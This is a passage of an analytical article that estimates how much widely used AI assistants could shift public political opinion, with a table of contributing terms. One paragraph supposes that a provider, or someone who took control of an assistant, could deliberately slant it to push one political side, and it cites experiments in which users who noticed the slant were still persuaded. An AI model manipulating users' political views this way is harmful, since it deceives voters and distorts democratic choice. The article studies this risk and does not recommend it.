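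Four large sources are riskier than a hundred small ones, even if no individual source is more biased, because their slants are less likely to cancel out. Suppose each provider leans left or right at random and by the same amount. The typical net slant, as a fraction of one provider's slant, is the square root of the sum of the squared audience shares. With 100 equally popular newspapers, it is 0.1. If the four companies divide the audience in proportion to the figures above, it is about 0.55. This calculation ignores the many people who use more than one assistant.

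The slants may not be independent either. Developers train their models on much the same text, and assistants often make the same mistakes, as when six of them got Pennsylvania's ballot rule wrong. In a second experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were all more persuasive when they argued for the Democratic position. Compared with people who had no conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded 26% of those who opposed the Democratic position and 12% of those who opposed the Republican one. But each model argued against the participant's own view, so the people who heard Democratic arguments may simply have been easier to persuade.

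A provider, or someone who gained control of its assistant, could also slant the assistant deliberately. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could still give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If an assistant used by 44% of the public pushed one side as hard as the models in the British experiments did, the formula gives a shift in public opinion of 1.7 points after a month. Users and journalists might well notice the slant, but in Fisher and colleagues' experiment, the roughly half of users who recognised it changed their views just as much as the others.

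Many people use assistants often enough for effects to build up. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) puts the share of daily users at 24%. If a daily user has one conversation a day and 3.9% of conversations touch on politics, as in Zu's data, that user has about 14 political conversations a year.

Trust could add to this, since most British voters who had used chatbots for politics thought the answers were accurate. Users may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the contest between models and debaters, the share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

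### What could lower it

Assistants compete with many other sources. In the caucusai poll, 68% of voters expected to learn about candidates from news articles, 62% from friends, family or colleagues, and 53% from social media. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* found that 9% get news from chatbots at least sometimes and fewer than 1% prefer them to other sources. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reports that when news breaks, 1% turn to a chatbot first and 36% to a news organisation they prefer. If an assistant leaves out an argument and a voter hears it from her brother the next day, she may lose whatever slant she picked up from the assistant.

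The people who are easiest to persuade also seem least likely to ask a chatbot. Only 9% of voters who were undecided about the congressional elections expected to use one, compared with 15% of those backing Democrats and 17% of those backing Republicans. Zaller's theory describes the same difficulty, that people with weak opinions receive few messages. Users also choose their own topics. Those who ask about an issue they already care about probably have firmer views on it than the participants in experiments, who had to discuss topics the researchers chose.

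People trust assistants less when choosing a candidate. Verasight found that 63% of adults were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide whom to vote for. In the caucusai poll, 14% of voters said AI tools gave more accurate information about candidates than the candidates themselves, 36% said the candidates were more accurate, and another 36% said neither was accurate. If politicians keep accusing assistants of bias, more people may discount the answers, as participants did in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. They may also switch to assistants that share their politics. The assistants' effects on opinion would then cancel out in the national average, even as the two sides moved further apart.

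Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue from the record of the 2024 elections that people have overestimated AI's influence on results. Their reasons, summarised in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, include that mass persuasion is generally difficult, that the right audience is hard to reach, and that tailoring messages to individuals has limited value. These arguments are strong for campaigns and propagandists but apply less well to assistants, which people already seek out. The share of Americans who use chatbots has risen from 33% in 2024 to 49%.

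Some assistants have also become more willing to recommend candidates. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots did so before the midterms. By contrast, ChatGPT told the West Virginian voter that it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. An assistant that does this well will mostly reflect people's own priorities. Rafael Batista, who studies AI's effects on society at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that such users may leave "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." That added confidence is a real influence, but it would not appear in the net shift.

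### Which term matters most?

The terms are multiplied together, so doubling any of them doubles the result, but some could plausibly vary more than others. The table starts from the third scenario, in which ordinary answers partly cancel out and the net shift is 0.03 points. Each row changes one term.

| Term changed | Plausible range | Net shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 8% to 44% | 0.02 to 0.11 |
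| Effect of an ordinary answer | 0 to 4 points | 0 to 0.06 |
| Share lasting | 0.14 to 1 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Net direction | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.10 |

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have focused too much on how persuasive a message is and too little on how many people see it. The table supports this, since reach raises the result more than the effect of an answer does. For a campaign's own chatbot, reach matters more than everything else combined because so few people agree to talk to it.

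For the assistants people already use, net direction matters slightly more than reach. Net direction has the widest range in the table, and if answers lean equally in both directions, average opinion doesn't shift even when everyone asks. It also has the least evidence behind it. Surveys can track reach from month to month, but to measure net direction, researchers would need the answers that real users of each assistant receive on the same issue, weighted by how many people ask.
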